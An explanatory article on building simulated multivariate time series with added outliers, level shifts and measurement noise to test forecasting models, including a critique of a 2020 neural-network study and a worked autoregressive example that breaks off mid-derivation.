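# Simulated Multivariate Time Series with Added Outliers and Noise as Tests for Forecasting Models

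## Why forecasters are tested on simulated series, and what the series are made of

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as the hourly load on a power grid or the monthly sales of a shop. Forecasting means estimating its later values from its earlier ones. A series that records several quantities together, such as load, temperature and price, is multivariate, and each column of its data is one variable. Forecasting methods range from assuming that tomorrow will be like today to neural networks with millions of parameters. Researchers can't tell how accurate a model is from its design, so they compare models on test data.

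Some of those data are records of real events, and others are simulated. To simulate a series, a tester writes a rule that includes random draws (the data-generating process), runs it on a computer, and then adds whatever the test calls for, such as a few outliers, random error or a sudden jump in the level. A set of series built or chosen for this kind of test is called a test bed.

### What a record leaves out

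Someone who tests a model on recorded electricity demand and gets an average error of 8% cannot tell whether that is good. Demand depends partly on habit and weather and partly on chance, and the meters add errors, but the record holds only the sum. The true signal, the noise and the lowest error any model could reach are therefore unknown. Janßen, Schaller and Rosenhahn (2025) point out in *Benchmarking M-LTSF* (multivariate long-term time series forecasting) that the usual public benchmarks come with no account of measurement errors, sensor reliability or earlier cleaning. A low error on these benchmarks may mean that a model has learned the underlying pattern or only that it has closely fitted the noise.

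When a series is simulated, forecasters can know the best possible forecast in advance. In a random walk, for example, each value equals the one before it plus a new random shock with mean zero, so the best possible forecast is the last value, called the naive forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, simulated a random walk and ran three machine-learning models on it. The naive forecast had a root mean squared error of 0.96, a neural network 0.98, a support vector machine 1.00 and a random forest 1.01. On a recorded series, gaps this small would not show which method was best. Because the rule is known here, a model could have beaten the naive forecast only by luck. Exchange rates behave much like random walks, but nobody knows the rule that generates them. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that researchers keep proposing elaborate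 networks for exchange rates without a proper benchmark. One such paper forecast daily rates 720 days ahead from past rates alone.

Each time a modeller tunes a model and scores it again on the same recorded data, the chance grows that the model suits only those data. Seca (2021), in *TimeGym*, a paper on a Python library for generating test series, avoids this by drawing new series from the same rule for every test, and concludes that statistical corrections for repeated testing become unnecessary. New draws do prevent a model from being fitted to particular series, but a modeller who tunes for months against one generator will still end up with a model that suits that generator. Fresh series also help in testing time-series foundation models, which may have been trained on public benchmarks. These are large networks that learn from many series and then forecast new ones without further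 training.

Simulated series are less realistic than real ones, and a model that extrapolates straight lines will do very well on series made of straight lines. Seca acknowledges this limitation and still wants real data to check the modelling assumptions. Failing a simulated test is more informative than passing one. If a method cannot find a plain trend under mild noise, there is little reason to trust it with messier data, but passing shows only that it can find that trend.

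### Origin, horizon and windows

To test a forecasting model, the tester splits the series into a training window and a later test window. The model is fitted to the training window. The last observation in that window is the forecast origin, and the number of steps the model must predict beyond it is the horizon. The tester withholds the test window from the model and uses it to score the predictions. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that a model's errors on data it has already fitted do not reliably indicate its errors on new data.

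With 120 monthly values and a horizon of 12, the tester can use a fixed origin at month 108 and score one forecast, or roll the origin from month 96 to month 108 and score thirteen forecasts, most of which overlap. The choice matters more when the series contains an added outlier, because the score from a fixed origin then depends heavily on how far the outlier is from month 108. With simulated data, the tester can also reduce this dependence by generating a few hundred more series.

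### The base series

Many test beds start from an ARIMA process (autoregressive integrated moving average). Leave out the "integrated" part for a moment and the equation is

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

Here $y_t$ is the value at time $t$, $c$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock with mean zero, called the innovation. The $\phi$ weights set how much past values affect $y_t$, and the $\theta$ weights set how much past shocks affect it. For example, suppose $p=1$, $q=0$, $c=0$ and $\phi_1=0.5$, the series starts from zero, and a random number generator produces the innovations 2, 1 and −3. The series is then 2, followed by 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and 0.5 × 2 − 3 = −2.

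With suitable weights such a series is stationary, which Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines as having a constant mean, variance and autocorrelation over time. Sales and prices are seldom stationary. The remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the one before. The series 20, 23, 27, 32, 38 has the first differences 3, 4, 5, 6, and those have the differences 1, 1, 1. Each round shortens the series by one value. An ARIMA(p, d, q) process is a series that follows the equation above after $d$ rounds of differencing. To simulate one, the simulator generates the stationary series and then takes running totals $d$ times. For example, the innovations 2, 1, −3 have the running totals 2, 3, 0, which form the start of a random walk, or ARIMA(0, 1, 0).

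Hewamalage and colleagues remark that ARIMA models handle a wandering level only by differencing. Anyone can also difference a series before training a neural network on it. So if an ARIMA model beats a network trained without differencing on a test bed with $d=1$, the result may be due more to that omission than to the network.

Janßen and colleagues build their signals from power-law trends and sine, sawtooth and square waves instead of an ARIMA model. These signals have no random element once the generator has picked its settings. With either method, the result is the base series, before the tester adds outliers, breaks or measurement noise. In a multivariate test, the tester also has to decide whether the columns depend on each other.

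### Innovations, measurement noise and outliers

An innovation affects later values of the series as well as the current one. In the series above, with $\phi_1=0.5$, an innovation of 10 raises the current value by 10, the next by 5, and the one after by 2.5. Measurement noise is a random error that the tester adds to each value after generating the series, so an error of 10 today does not affect tomorrow's value. The two can look alike on a plot, but a good forecast should respond to an innovation and ignore a measurement error.

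The same distinction applies to single large events. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, trace it to a 1972 paper by Fox, who separated additive outliers from innovational ones. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, worked with four types, these two plus the temporary change and the level shift. The table shows what an event of size 10 adds to the series with $\phi_1=0.5$, from the time it occurs.

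| Type | At the event | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovational outlier | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Temporary change (decay 0.7) | 10 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.43 |
| Level shift | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The tester chooses the decay rate of a temporary change; Chen and Liu recommend 0.7. A rate of 0 produces an additive outlier, and a rate of 1 produces a level shift. Unlike the other types, an innovational outlier has a shape that depends on the process. In a random walk, every innovation has a permanent effect, so an innovational outlier is a level shift. In an autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.7, it looks the same as a temporary change with a decay rate of 0.7.

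If the event occurs at the forecast origin, the model receives the same 10 in all four cases (the first column of the table). Chen and Liu show that no statistical test can then separate the types, yet the right forecast of the next step differs by up to 10. Position also matters because, as Petropoulos and colleagues explain, the optimal ARIMA forecast is a weighted sum of past values, with the largest weights on those nearest the origin. An additive outlier of 10 may distort the forecast substantially when it is near the origin but barely change it when it is two hundred steps earlier.

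The word "noise" does not mean the same thing in every paper. Hewamalage and colleagues use white noise as the innovation that drives a random walk. Janßen and colleagues list five types of noise. One of them, Brownian noise, is itself a random walk, so its shocks persist in all later values. Another, "impulse noise", consists of sporadic spikes, which most statisticians would call outliers, though each spike is a narrow bump that can spread over neighbouring values. Two more grow and shrink with the trend or the seasonal wave.

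The word "outlier" is also used inconsistently. In *Revisiting Time Series Outlier Detection*, Lai, Zha and colleagues (2021) argue that existing definitions are ambiguous and propose five types, two for single points and three for whole stretches. One of these, the trend outlier, permanently shifts the mean. In lecture notes from the University of North Carolina, the preferred term for a lasting effect is "change point", not "outlier". A level shift is the simplest case of what econometricians call a regime shift, a lasting change in the level, trend, variance or dependence of the process.

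An outlier of a given size can move a point by different amounts, depending on how the outlier is defined. Chen and Liu add the outlier to the existing value. For their "global" outliers, Lai and colleagues replace the value with the series mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the mean is 0, the standard deviation 1 and the original value 2, a positive outlier of three standard deviations moves the point up by 3, to 5, under the first method and up by 1, to 3, under the second.

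### How much noise, and how good a forecast could be

Testers usually state the amount of measurement noise as a signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{variance of the signal}}{\text{variance of the noise}}$$

A signal with variance 4 and noise with variance 1 have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6 decibels, and equal variances give 0 decibels. Janßen and colleagues use the plain ratio, from 1 to 1000, which corresponds to 0 to 30 decibels.

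The signal-to-noise ratio is an unreliable guide to how clean or predictable a series is. The variance of a steadily rising series grows with its length, so doubling the length of a straight ramp quadruples its variance and raises the ratio by 6 decibels, even though the noise in each observation is the same. The ratio also ignores innovations. If the base series consists of independent random draws with no measurement noise, the ratio is infinite, but past values don't help predict future ones.

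A better benchmark is the optimal forecast, which has the lowest expected error for a known process. No model can beat it on average, though a poor model can do so over a short test window. For the series with $\phi_1=0.5$ and innovations of variance 1, the best one-step forecast is half the last value, and its expected squared error is 1, the variance of the next innovation. Two steps ahead, there are two unseen innovations, and the first carries over at half its size, so the expected squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. At longer horizons the expected squared error rises towards 1.33, the variance of the series itself, and past values no longer help.

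Seca instead scores forecasts against the series without its noise, which the TimeGym paper treats as the optimal forecast. This works when the signal is a fixed function, such as a trend plus a seasonal wave, but not for one of the paper's own generators, in which a Markov chain switches the series at random between states. The noise-free series then contains unpredictable jumps, so even a perfect model could not match it.

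The observed error measures a forecast against the noisy values, and the clean-signal error measures it against the signal beneath them. Only simulation allows the second measurement, which Janßen and colleagues make by training on noisy data and scoring on clean data. The two errors differ greatly when the noise is heavy. For example, if two models have clean-signal mean squared errors of 0.5 and 1.0 and the noise has variance 4, their observed errors will be around 4.5 and 5.0. The first model's clean-signal error is half the second's, but its observed error is only about 10% lower.

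### Scoring the forecasts

Here $e_t$ is the actual value minus the forecast, $H$ is the number of forecasts, and $n$ is the length of the training window. The last column of the table, which follows Petropoulos and colleagues, gives the point in the range of possible outcomes that minimizes the expected error when used as the forecast.

| Measure | Formula | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | $\frac{1}{H}\sum e_t^2$ | mean |
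| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | $\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$ | mean |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | $\frac{1}{H}\sum \lvert e_t\rvert$ | median |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | $\frac{100}{H}\sum \lvert e_t / y_t\rvert$ | a median weighted towards small values |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | MAE divided by $\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} \lvert y_t - y_{t-1}\rvert$ | median |

Mean squared error (MSE) gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error (MAE) does. Errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and errors of 0, 0, 0, 4 have the same MAE, but their MSEs are 1 and 4. A single outlier in the test window can therefore decide a ranking by MSE, and so can differences in scale between series. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) reports Chatfield's re-examination of the M-Competition, an early forecasting contest on 1001 series. Five series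 dominated the RMSE rankings, and the other 996 had little effect.

MAPE removes the scale of the data by dividing each error by the actual value, which inflates errors when that value is near zero. A forecast of 100.5 for a true value of 100 has an error of 0.5%, while a forecast of 0.6 for a true value of 0.1 misses by the same amount and has an error of 500%. When the true value is exactly zero, MAPE is undefined. Armstrong and Collopy restrict it to data with a meaningful zero, yet Hewamalage and colleagues find papers that apply it to series lying between −1 and 1. Simulated series are especially prone to this problem because an ARIMA column with no constant and no differencing often crosses zero. TimeGym uses a symmetric variant that divides by the average of the actual value and the forecast, which can also be close to zero.

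*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed MASE for this reason. MASE divides a model's average absolute error by the average one-step error of the naive forecast inside the training window, so a value of 2 means errors about twice that size. A model with a MASE above 1 may still beat the naive forecast over the same horizon. For a random walk, the naive forecast itself has an expected MASE of about 4 at sixteen steps ahead, because its error grows with the square root of the horizon.

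Outliers planted in the training window can lower MASE by inflating its divisor, the average absolute one-step change. If a window has 100 changes with an average size of 1, an additive outlier of 50 in the middle raises two of them to about 50. The divisor nearly doubles, and every model's MASE falls by almost half even if its forecasts stay the same. Using the clean series' divisor for scores both with and without outliers avoids this.

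Forecasters disagree about how many error measures to report. In the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, Panagiotelis asks for a diverse set when benchmarking, while Kolassa writes that it usually makes no sense to score one point forecast with several. Kolassa's position is more logical, because a forecast of the median should not be penalized for missing the mean. The disagreement hardly matters when the innovations and noise are Gaussian, since the mean and median coincide, but it does matter when the outliers all point upwards and pull the mean above the median.

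### Software, and what to ask of a test bed

Simulating these series and adding outliers takes little code. In the statistical language R, the function `arima.sim` generates ARIMA series, and the package tsoutliers, documented in López-de-Lacalle's *Detection of Outliers in Time Series*, adds Chen and Liu's four types of outlier. The UNC notes use both to generate four series of 500 values, including a random walk and an autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.7, and to add one event at position 100 to a copy of each. On the autoregressive series, the temporary change (size 15, decay 0.7) and the innovational outlier (size 10) have the same shape, so using both would test a model on the same kind of disturbance twice. In Python, TimeGym combines trend, seasonality, noise, drift, missing values and anomalies.

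Simulated data are easy to make, so a reader should ask who made them. A researcher who designs both the model and its test series can unintentionally pick series that suit the model, and Petropoulos and colleagues list the choice of test data among the reasons a new method can look better than it is. It also matters what the tester varied and what stayed fixed. The UNC series are a small paired design that uses the same 500 draws with and without one event, so a change in a model's error must come from the event. If the notes had drawn a new base series each time, random differences between the series would also have affected the error, and averaging those out takes far more than the three series TimeGym generates per challenge.

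Finally, a model's result should be compared with at least a naive forecast and a well-fitted ARIMA model, and with the optimal forecast where the process allows it. On the autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.5, a mean squared error of 1.4 is 40% above that of the optimal forecast at one step ahead, but only about 5% above it at ten steps.

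## A 2020 recipe: ARIMA columns, a step function, outliers and Gaussian noise

Tadayon and Iwashita (2020), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Time Series Forecasting Using Neural Networks*, combined most of these ingredients in one set of simulated series: autocorrelated columns, a jump in level, outliers and measurement noise. They used the series to compare seven neural networks, and to test whether a network forecasts better when it is given several columns and whether it helps to sort the series into similar groups first. Their one-paragraph instructions for building the data are easy to follow but omit most of the numbers needed to repeat the experiment.

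### The steps and the settings

For each multivariate series, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Simulate columns of length $L$ from ARIMA models with random autoregressive and moving-average coefficients, and give each column a different range of values.
2. Replace every value with its absolute value, so that the columns contain no negative numbers.
3. Append any number of further columns that equal a constant $C_1$ up to time $t_1$ and another constant $C_2$ from then on.
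4. In each column, overwrite $L_1$ values with numbers larger than the column's maximum and $L_2$ values with zeros. These are the outliers.
5. Add Gaussian noise to each column, with a variance that depends on the column's range.

A separate routine creates static features, which are numbers that describe a series and do not change over time. For each feature, the tester sets a type and a range, then draws one value per series.

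Tadayon and Iwashita generated 400 series, each with three columns of 400 steps, and added ten outliers to every column, or 2.5% of its values. Each series also got five continuous static features. They named the columns oil, water and gas, but the names are only labels.

### Random coefficients can make a series explode

The instruction to use random coefficients needs a check that the paper does not mention. With one autoregressive coefficient, a series is stationary only if the coefficient lies between −1 and 1. At 1.1, every shock grows by 10% a step, and after 400 steps it is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ times its original size. With two coefficients, as Lucena, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Interpretable Autoregressive Estimation with Neural Network Backpropagation*, set out, three conditions must hold:

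$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 < 1, \qquad \alpha_2 - \alpha_1 < 1, \qquad |\alpha_2| < 1$$

With coefficients 0.8 and 0.5, the series grows by about 21% a step because they add up to 1.3, even though each is below 1. The pair 1.56 and −0.81 gives a stationary series with a cycle of about twelve steps, although one coefficient is well above 1. For any order $p$, the series is stationary if every solution of $x^p = \alpha_1 x^{p-1} + \dots + \alpha_p$, real or complex, has an absolute value below 1.

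Unstable draws are common. If a tester draws two coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, a quarter of the pairs fail the test, so about 300 of 1,200 columns made this way would be explosive. In *Stability index of linear random dynamical systems*, Cima, Gasull and Mañosa (2019) drew all the coefficients of a linear difference equation from a normal distribution, including the one on the newest value. The chance of a stable equation was 1/2 at order one and about 0.304 at order two. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) simulate series to train forecasting networks. They plot a diverging process of order ten with unconstrained random coefficients and call such series useless for training.

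The simplest remedy is to redraw the coefficients until they give a stationary process, as *On the parameter estimation of ARMA(p,q) model by approximate Bayesian computation* (2019) does. This works well for one or two coefficients but badly for many. The coefficients of a stationary autoregressive process of order five can have absolute values up to 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. If they are drawn uniformly within those limits, only about one draw in 10,000 is stationary.

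Lucena and colleagues avoid the waste by drawing partial autocorrelations instead. The partial autocorrelation at lag $k$, written $s_k$, is the correlation between two values $k$ steps apart once the values between them have been taken into account. Any set of numbers between −1 and 1 is allowed, and the Durbin-Levinson recursion turns them into coefficients of a stationary process:

$$\alpha_{k,k} = s_k, \qquad \alpha_{k,j} = \alpha_{k-1,j} - s_k\,\alpha_{k-1,k-j}$$

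For example, $s_1 = 0.5$ and $s_2 = -0.6$ give $\alpha_2 = -0.6$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The distribution of the $s_k$ still matters. Lucena and colleagues use beta distributions chosen to spread the coefficients evenly over the stationary region. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) draws five partial autocorrelations uniformly between −0.9 and 0.9 and gets the coefficients 0.669, 0.040, −0.458, 0.927 and −0.197, which add up to 0.98. If they added up to 1, the process would wander like a random walk. This one comes close, because part of each shock fades by only about 1% a step. A column can therefore pass the stationarity check and still drift for a hundred steps or more.

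Oreshkin and colleagues draw the solutions of the equation directly, each with a random angle and a random size below some maximum, and multiply them out to get the coefficients. The maximum controls how long a shock affects the series. At a size of 0.9, half of the shock is gone after about seven steps, and at 0.99, after about 69. Ordinary and seasonal coefficients that are each stable alone can be unstable together, so Oreshkin and colleagues flip a coin to decide which kind to keep in each series.

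Starting values also affect the early points of a simulated series, so Lucena and colleagues generate 1,500 points and discard the first 500. The R function `arima.sim` also uses a burn-in period and checks the model for stationarity, according to R Documentation's *Simulate from an ARIMA Model*. Tadayon and Iwashita mention R packages for other steps but don't name a simulator. If they used `arima.sim`, it probably kept out explosive columns, but if they wrote their own loop, we can't tell whether such columns were excluded.

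A baseline ARIMA model can also fail on columns near the edge of the stationary region. Lucena and colleagues fitted autoregressive models to 125,000 series with a standard R routine, which failed on 55% of them. They attribute the failures to the shape of the likelihood near the edge. However, at order one the failures begin abruptly at a coefficient of 0.7616, which is not very near 1 but is the hyperbolic tangent of 1. Their own method passes coefficients through the inverse of that function, so I think a transformation applied twice in the code is at least as likely a cause.

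### What the later steps do to a column

The table follows six values of one column through the procedure. The column is autoregressive with a coefficient of 0.5, and the innovations are 2, 1, −3, 4, −0.5 and −1.5. The last two rows give running totals, because the networks had to forecast a running total.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated column | 2 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
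| Absolute values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One spike and one zero planted | 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise added | 2.3 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 2.9 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Running total of the absolute values | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Running total of the final column | 2.3 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 17.3 |

Taking absolute values suits quantities such as gas output, which cannot be negative, but the result is no longer an ARIMA series. An observed 2 could have come from a simulated 2 or −2, and the next value depends on which it was. For a Gaussian column that varies around zero, a correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5 between neighbouring values becomes about +0.22. The tester therefore loses the simple formula for the optimal forecast, which was the main reason for simulating an ARIMA process. Columns that stay far above zero are unaffected. A column with one round of differencing is at high risk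 if it comes from `arima.sim`, because that function starts the running total at zero, where sign changes are likely. A tester who needs positive values could instead simulate the logarithm of the series as an ARIMA process and exponentiate it, and would still know the best forecast.

The jump in level is in its own column, so a network that forecasts an ARIMA column receives the jump only as an extra input, and nothing in the recipe connects that input to the target. The network's errors therefore don't show how a level shift in the target would affect it. If gas is the step column, the jump may come after step 100, where the inputs end, and in that case no model could predict it.

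A planted zero stands out only if the column's values are well above zero. In a Gaussian column that varies around zero, values near zero are the most common after taking absolute values, so a planted zero is among the least unusual values. The spikes do stand out as additive outliers in the gas column, but in a running total each one becomes a level shift. In the table, the spike at step 3 raises every later total by 7.

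The noise is added last, so it changes the outliers too. In the example, the planted zero becomes −0.2, so the column has a negative value again, which taking absolute values was meant to prevent. If the noise were added before the outliers, the zeros would stay exactly zero, as in the record of a sensor that has dropped out, and a one-line rule would find them. The order used by Tadayon and Iwashita fits a different case, in which output really did stop for a moment and an imprecise meter recorded it. The size of the noise also depends on whether the tester measures the range before or after adding the outliers. In the example, the range is 2 before and 9 after, so noise scaled to the later range would be 4.5 times as large.

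### What the description leaves out

| Not stated | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| ARIMA orders, distribution of the coefficients, any stability check | The columns may settle, wander or explode |
| How many of the three columns are step functions; $C_1$, $C_2$ and $t_1$ | Gas could be an ARIMA column or a step |
| Size and position of the spikes; how the ten outliers divide into spikes and zeros | With random positions, about 2.5 of the ten fall in the 100 steps that the networks read |
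| Noise variance, and whether the range includes the spikes | The signal-to-noise ratio is unknown |
| Whether the target total includes the outliers and noise | If it does, the networks lose points for spikes that nobody could predict |
| Whether cleaning and clustering used 100 steps or all 400 | With all 400, information about the future reaches the forecasts |
| Whether the networks received rescaled values | On raw values, the largest series dominate the training |

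### The task and the results

The networks always read the first 100 steps of a series and forecast one number, the running total of gas at step 150, 200, 300 or 400. Tadayon and Iwashita used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 400 series into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. If every series supplied one training example, each network learned from 320 examples, which is very few for this kind of model.

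Most of the networks build on long short-term memory (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step while keeping a memory of earlier steps. The best overall was a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sequence in both directions. It had the lowest RMSE at steps 150 (9,216), 300 (50,679) and 400 (65,593). Another network, Model 4, did better at step 200, with an RMSE of 24,288.

These numbers are hard to judge because Tadayon and Iwashita report neither the typical size of the totals nor the error of any simple method. They did not fit an ARIMA model, though ARIMA models generated the columns. An obvious baseline assumes that gas keeps coming at the average rate of the first 100 steps and multiplies the total so far by 1.5. For a column like the one in the table, without outliers or noise, I estimate that this would miss the total at step 150 by 4% to 5% on average. The seven networks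 had mean percentage errors of 34% to 71%. If the columns were random walks, carrying the last value forward would miss by very roughly a fifth of the typical total. So either the columns wander a great deal or the networks had learned rather little. Reporting the baseline's error would have shown which.

Between steps 300 and 400, the RMSE of the bidirectional LSTM rises from 50,679 to 65,593, while its percentage error falls from 38.5% to 18.2%. A steadily growing column adds only about a third to its total over those 100 steps, far too little to explain the drop. New data for each horizon might explain it, but the paper contains no comment on this.

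### Do the other columns help?

Tadayon and Iwashita conclude that adding predictors will not necessarily improve the forecast. They tested this on two networks. The table gives the RMSE of the first, Model 1, with different input columns.

| Inputs | Step 150 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 9,685 | 27,006 | 57,650 | 71,669 |
| Oil and gas | 10,218 | 27,169 | 58,131 | 72,662 |
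| Water and gas | 10,040 | 26,831 | 60,066 | 69,787 |
| All three | 10,320 | 26,638 | 55,663 | 72,563 |
| Oil and water | 39,450 | 56,527 | 84,660 | 86,701 |

Adding oil, water or both to gas as inputs changes the error by less than 7%, raising or lowering it. Without gas, the error at step 150 is four times as large. Tadayon and Iwashita take this as a sign that oil and water are poor predictors of gas.

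The oil and water columns probably contain no information about gas because of how the columns were made. The description includes no link between columns, and according to the paper's introduction, ARIMA models handle only one variable at a time. Each column therefore probably came from its own model with its own random draws, though the paper never states that the columns are independent. If so, no network could have gained from oil and water, and the small losses at step 150 are to be expected when a network has 320 examples, each with 100 or 200 irrelevant numbers added. A real test needs columns in which one variable affects another.

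The last row of the table gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation of the totals. A network with no relevant input can do no better than forecast the average total, so its RMSE should be close to that standard deviation or somewhat above it. On that assumption, the gas column let Model 1 account for about 94% of the variance at step 150 but only 32% at step 400. Model 1 does better at step 150 partly because the total there includes the first 100 steps, which the network has already received as input. At step 400, those steps are only a quarter of the period.

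The same doubt applies to the static features. Tadayon and Iwashita built several networks that combine them with the series, and concluded that static data does not necessarily lower the error. But the routine draws the five features from ranges that the tester sets, independently of the series. Unless the paper omits a connection, they are random numbers, and a network can only ignore them or overfit them. In a real data set, a static feature such as the depth of a well or the size of a shop could matter a lot. A simple fix would be to let one feature set a parameter in the simulator, such as the average level of the gas column.

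### The gain from clustering

Tadayon and Iwashita clustered the series, sorting them into groups of similar ones, and gave each group its own network. They tried three clustering methods. Dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes the time axes of two series to line them up before comparing them, took 1,352 seconds on one column. The other two methods first reduce each series to a list of features, such as its autocorrelation (method A, 13 seconds) or its Fourier coefficients (method B, 276 seconds).

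Clustering with time warping split the 400 series into groups of 94, 188 and 118. The best network in each group had an RMSE at step 150 of 13,493, 4,028 and 7,891, respectively. The average of these, weighted by group size, is 7,392, which is 20% lower than the 9,216 of the best network without clustering.

But RMSEs cannot be averaged in this way. If one half of the series has an RMSE of 1 and the other half 3, the average is 2, while the RMSE of all the series together is $\sqrt{(1 + 9)/2} \approx 2.24$. The average is never higher than the true figure, and it is lower whenever the groups differ. The correct method is to square each RMSE, take the weighted average and then the square root:

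$$\sqrt{\tfrac{94}{400}\,13{,}493^2 + \tfrac{188}{400}\,4{,}028^2 + \tfrac{118}{400}\,7{,}891^2} \approx 8{,}293$$

That is 10% below 9,216, half the gain in the paper. The next table repeats the calculation for all three methods.

| Clustering | Group sizes | Averaged RMSE | Against 9,216 | Pooled RMSE | Against 9,216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time warping | 94, 188, 118 | 7,392 | −20% | 8,293 | −10% |
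| Method A | 142, 258 | 9,069 | −2% | 9,825 | +7% |
| Method B | 230, 170 | 7,622 | −17% | 8,251 | −10% |

Method A now does worse than no clustering, and method B does slightly better than time warping in a fifth of the computing time. The pooled figures are approximate because the paper does not explain how it combined the five folds.

Choosing the best of seven networks separately in each group adds a further advantage. The choice used the same scores that the paper then reports, so clustering had three chances to pick a lucky winner and the unclustered run had one. Comparing each network with itself removes this. For the bidirectional LSTM the pooled RMSE is 9,187 with time warping and 9,216 without, a gain of 0.3%. Weaker networks gained more, up to 24% for Model 6. (The figures for Model 7 disagree between two tables.)

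The claim still has some support. Mean absolute errors can be averaged, and choosing the best network in each group lowers the average by 12%. The percentage error improves far more, from 33.9% to 20.4%. I suspect differences in scale explain this. A network trained on all the series at once mainly fits the large ones, while a network trained on a group of small series can fit them properly. If so, dividing each series by its own average might help as much as clustering. The recipe doesn't build groups into the simulated data, though it easily could have, so nobody can check whether the clusters are correct.

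### No run without the outliers

Tadayon and Iwashita call outlier removal a crucial step and write that outliers left in place harm both clustering and forecasting. As evidence, they show plots of columns before and after cleaning. Because they added every outlier themselves, they could have counted how many the method found and how many good values it removed, but they report neither count.

The method is also a doubtful match for the data. They describe an algorithm that splits a series into trend, season and remainder, and name `tsclean` in R as an example. That approach suits seasonal series, but the recipe has no seasonal component. Hyndman explains in the function's documentation, *tsclean*, that it uses that kind of decomposition only for seasonal series and a general smoother for the rest, then replaces outliers by linear interpolation. Interpolation needs the values before and after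 the outlier. If the cleaning ran on all 400 steps, the replacement for an outlier at step 100 would depend partly on the value at step 101, which the network is not supposed to have.

Every reported run includes the outliers, the noise and the cleaning, and all the tables describe the same 400 series with ten outliers per column. Tadayon and Iwashita say an advantage of their recipe is that a tester can easily change the noise variance and the number of outliers, but they changed neither. The study therefore did not measure robustness and provides no evidence for or against cleaning.

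Three more runs would have been enough to measure the effect of the outliers, for one network and one horizon:

| Run | Outliers | Cleaning | What the comparison gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | yes | yes | |
| Extra run A | yes | no | Against the published run: the benefit of cleaning |
| Extra run B | no | no | Against run A: the harm done by the outliers |
| Extra run C | no | yes | Against run B: the harm done by cleaning good data |

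All four runs need the same base series, noise and five folds, and the target has to be the total of the column without outliers. Otherwise the runs would differ in their targets as well as their inputs. A network's error also varies with its random starting weights, so each run should be repeated a few times, and any difference between runs that is smaller than the spread across repeats should be ignored. A fifth run without noise would show the effect of the noise in the same way. The bidirectional LSTM took 1,900 seconds for step 150 on the laptop that Tadayon and Iwashita used, so runs A to C would have taken a little over an hour and a half.

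## One autoregressive series worked by hand: what noise, an outlier and a level shift do to a forecast

With a simple series, a forecaster can work out by hand what noise and outliers each do to a forecast, which the 2020 study left unmeasured. The example in this section is autoregressive, with a mean of zero, a coefficient of 0.8 and Gaussian innovations of variance 1:

$$x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

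The variance $V$ of the series satisfies $V = 0.64V + 1$, so $V = 1/0.36 ≈ 2.78$. Neighbouring values have a covariance of 0.8 × 2.78 = 2.22. The optimal one-step forecast is 0.8 times the last value, with an expected squared error of 1.

### Measurement noise

Suppose a meter adds independent noise $w_t$ of variance 1 to every value, so that the forecaster receives $y_t = x_t + w_t$. The signal-to-noise ratio is $10\log_{10} 2.78$, or 4.4 decibels. The noise raises the variance from 2.78 to 3.78, but the covariance between neighbours stays at 2.22 because the noise in one value is unrelated to the signal or noise in the next. The correlation between neighbours therefore falls from 0.80 to 2.22/3.78 = 0.59, and a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), fitted to a long noisy series will have a coefficient of about 0.59.

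Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, give the general rule that if noise makes up a share λ of the total variance, the estimate shrinks to (1 − λ) times the true coefficient. Here λ is 1/3.78, or 26%. In their data on the daily moods of eight women, measurement error made up roughly 30% to 50% of the variance. With a true coefficient of 0.8, that much noise would give estimates between 0.56 and 0.40.

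The noisy series is no longer an AR(1) process. Two steps apart, its values have a correlation of 0.64 × 2.78/3.78 = 0.47, while an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.59 would have 0.35. The correlation drops sharply once and then fades by only a fifth per step. To find the right model, subtract 0.8 times the previous noisy value from the current one:

$$y_t - 0.8\,y_{t-1} = e_t + w_t - 0.8\,w_{t-1}$$

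The right-hand side has variance 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64 and a covariance of −0.8 with its neighbour. Beyond one step the covariance is zero. A moving average $u_t + \theta u_{t-1}$ has the same pattern if

$$\sigma_u^2(1+\theta^2) = 2.64, \qquad \sigma_u^2\,\theta = -0.8$$

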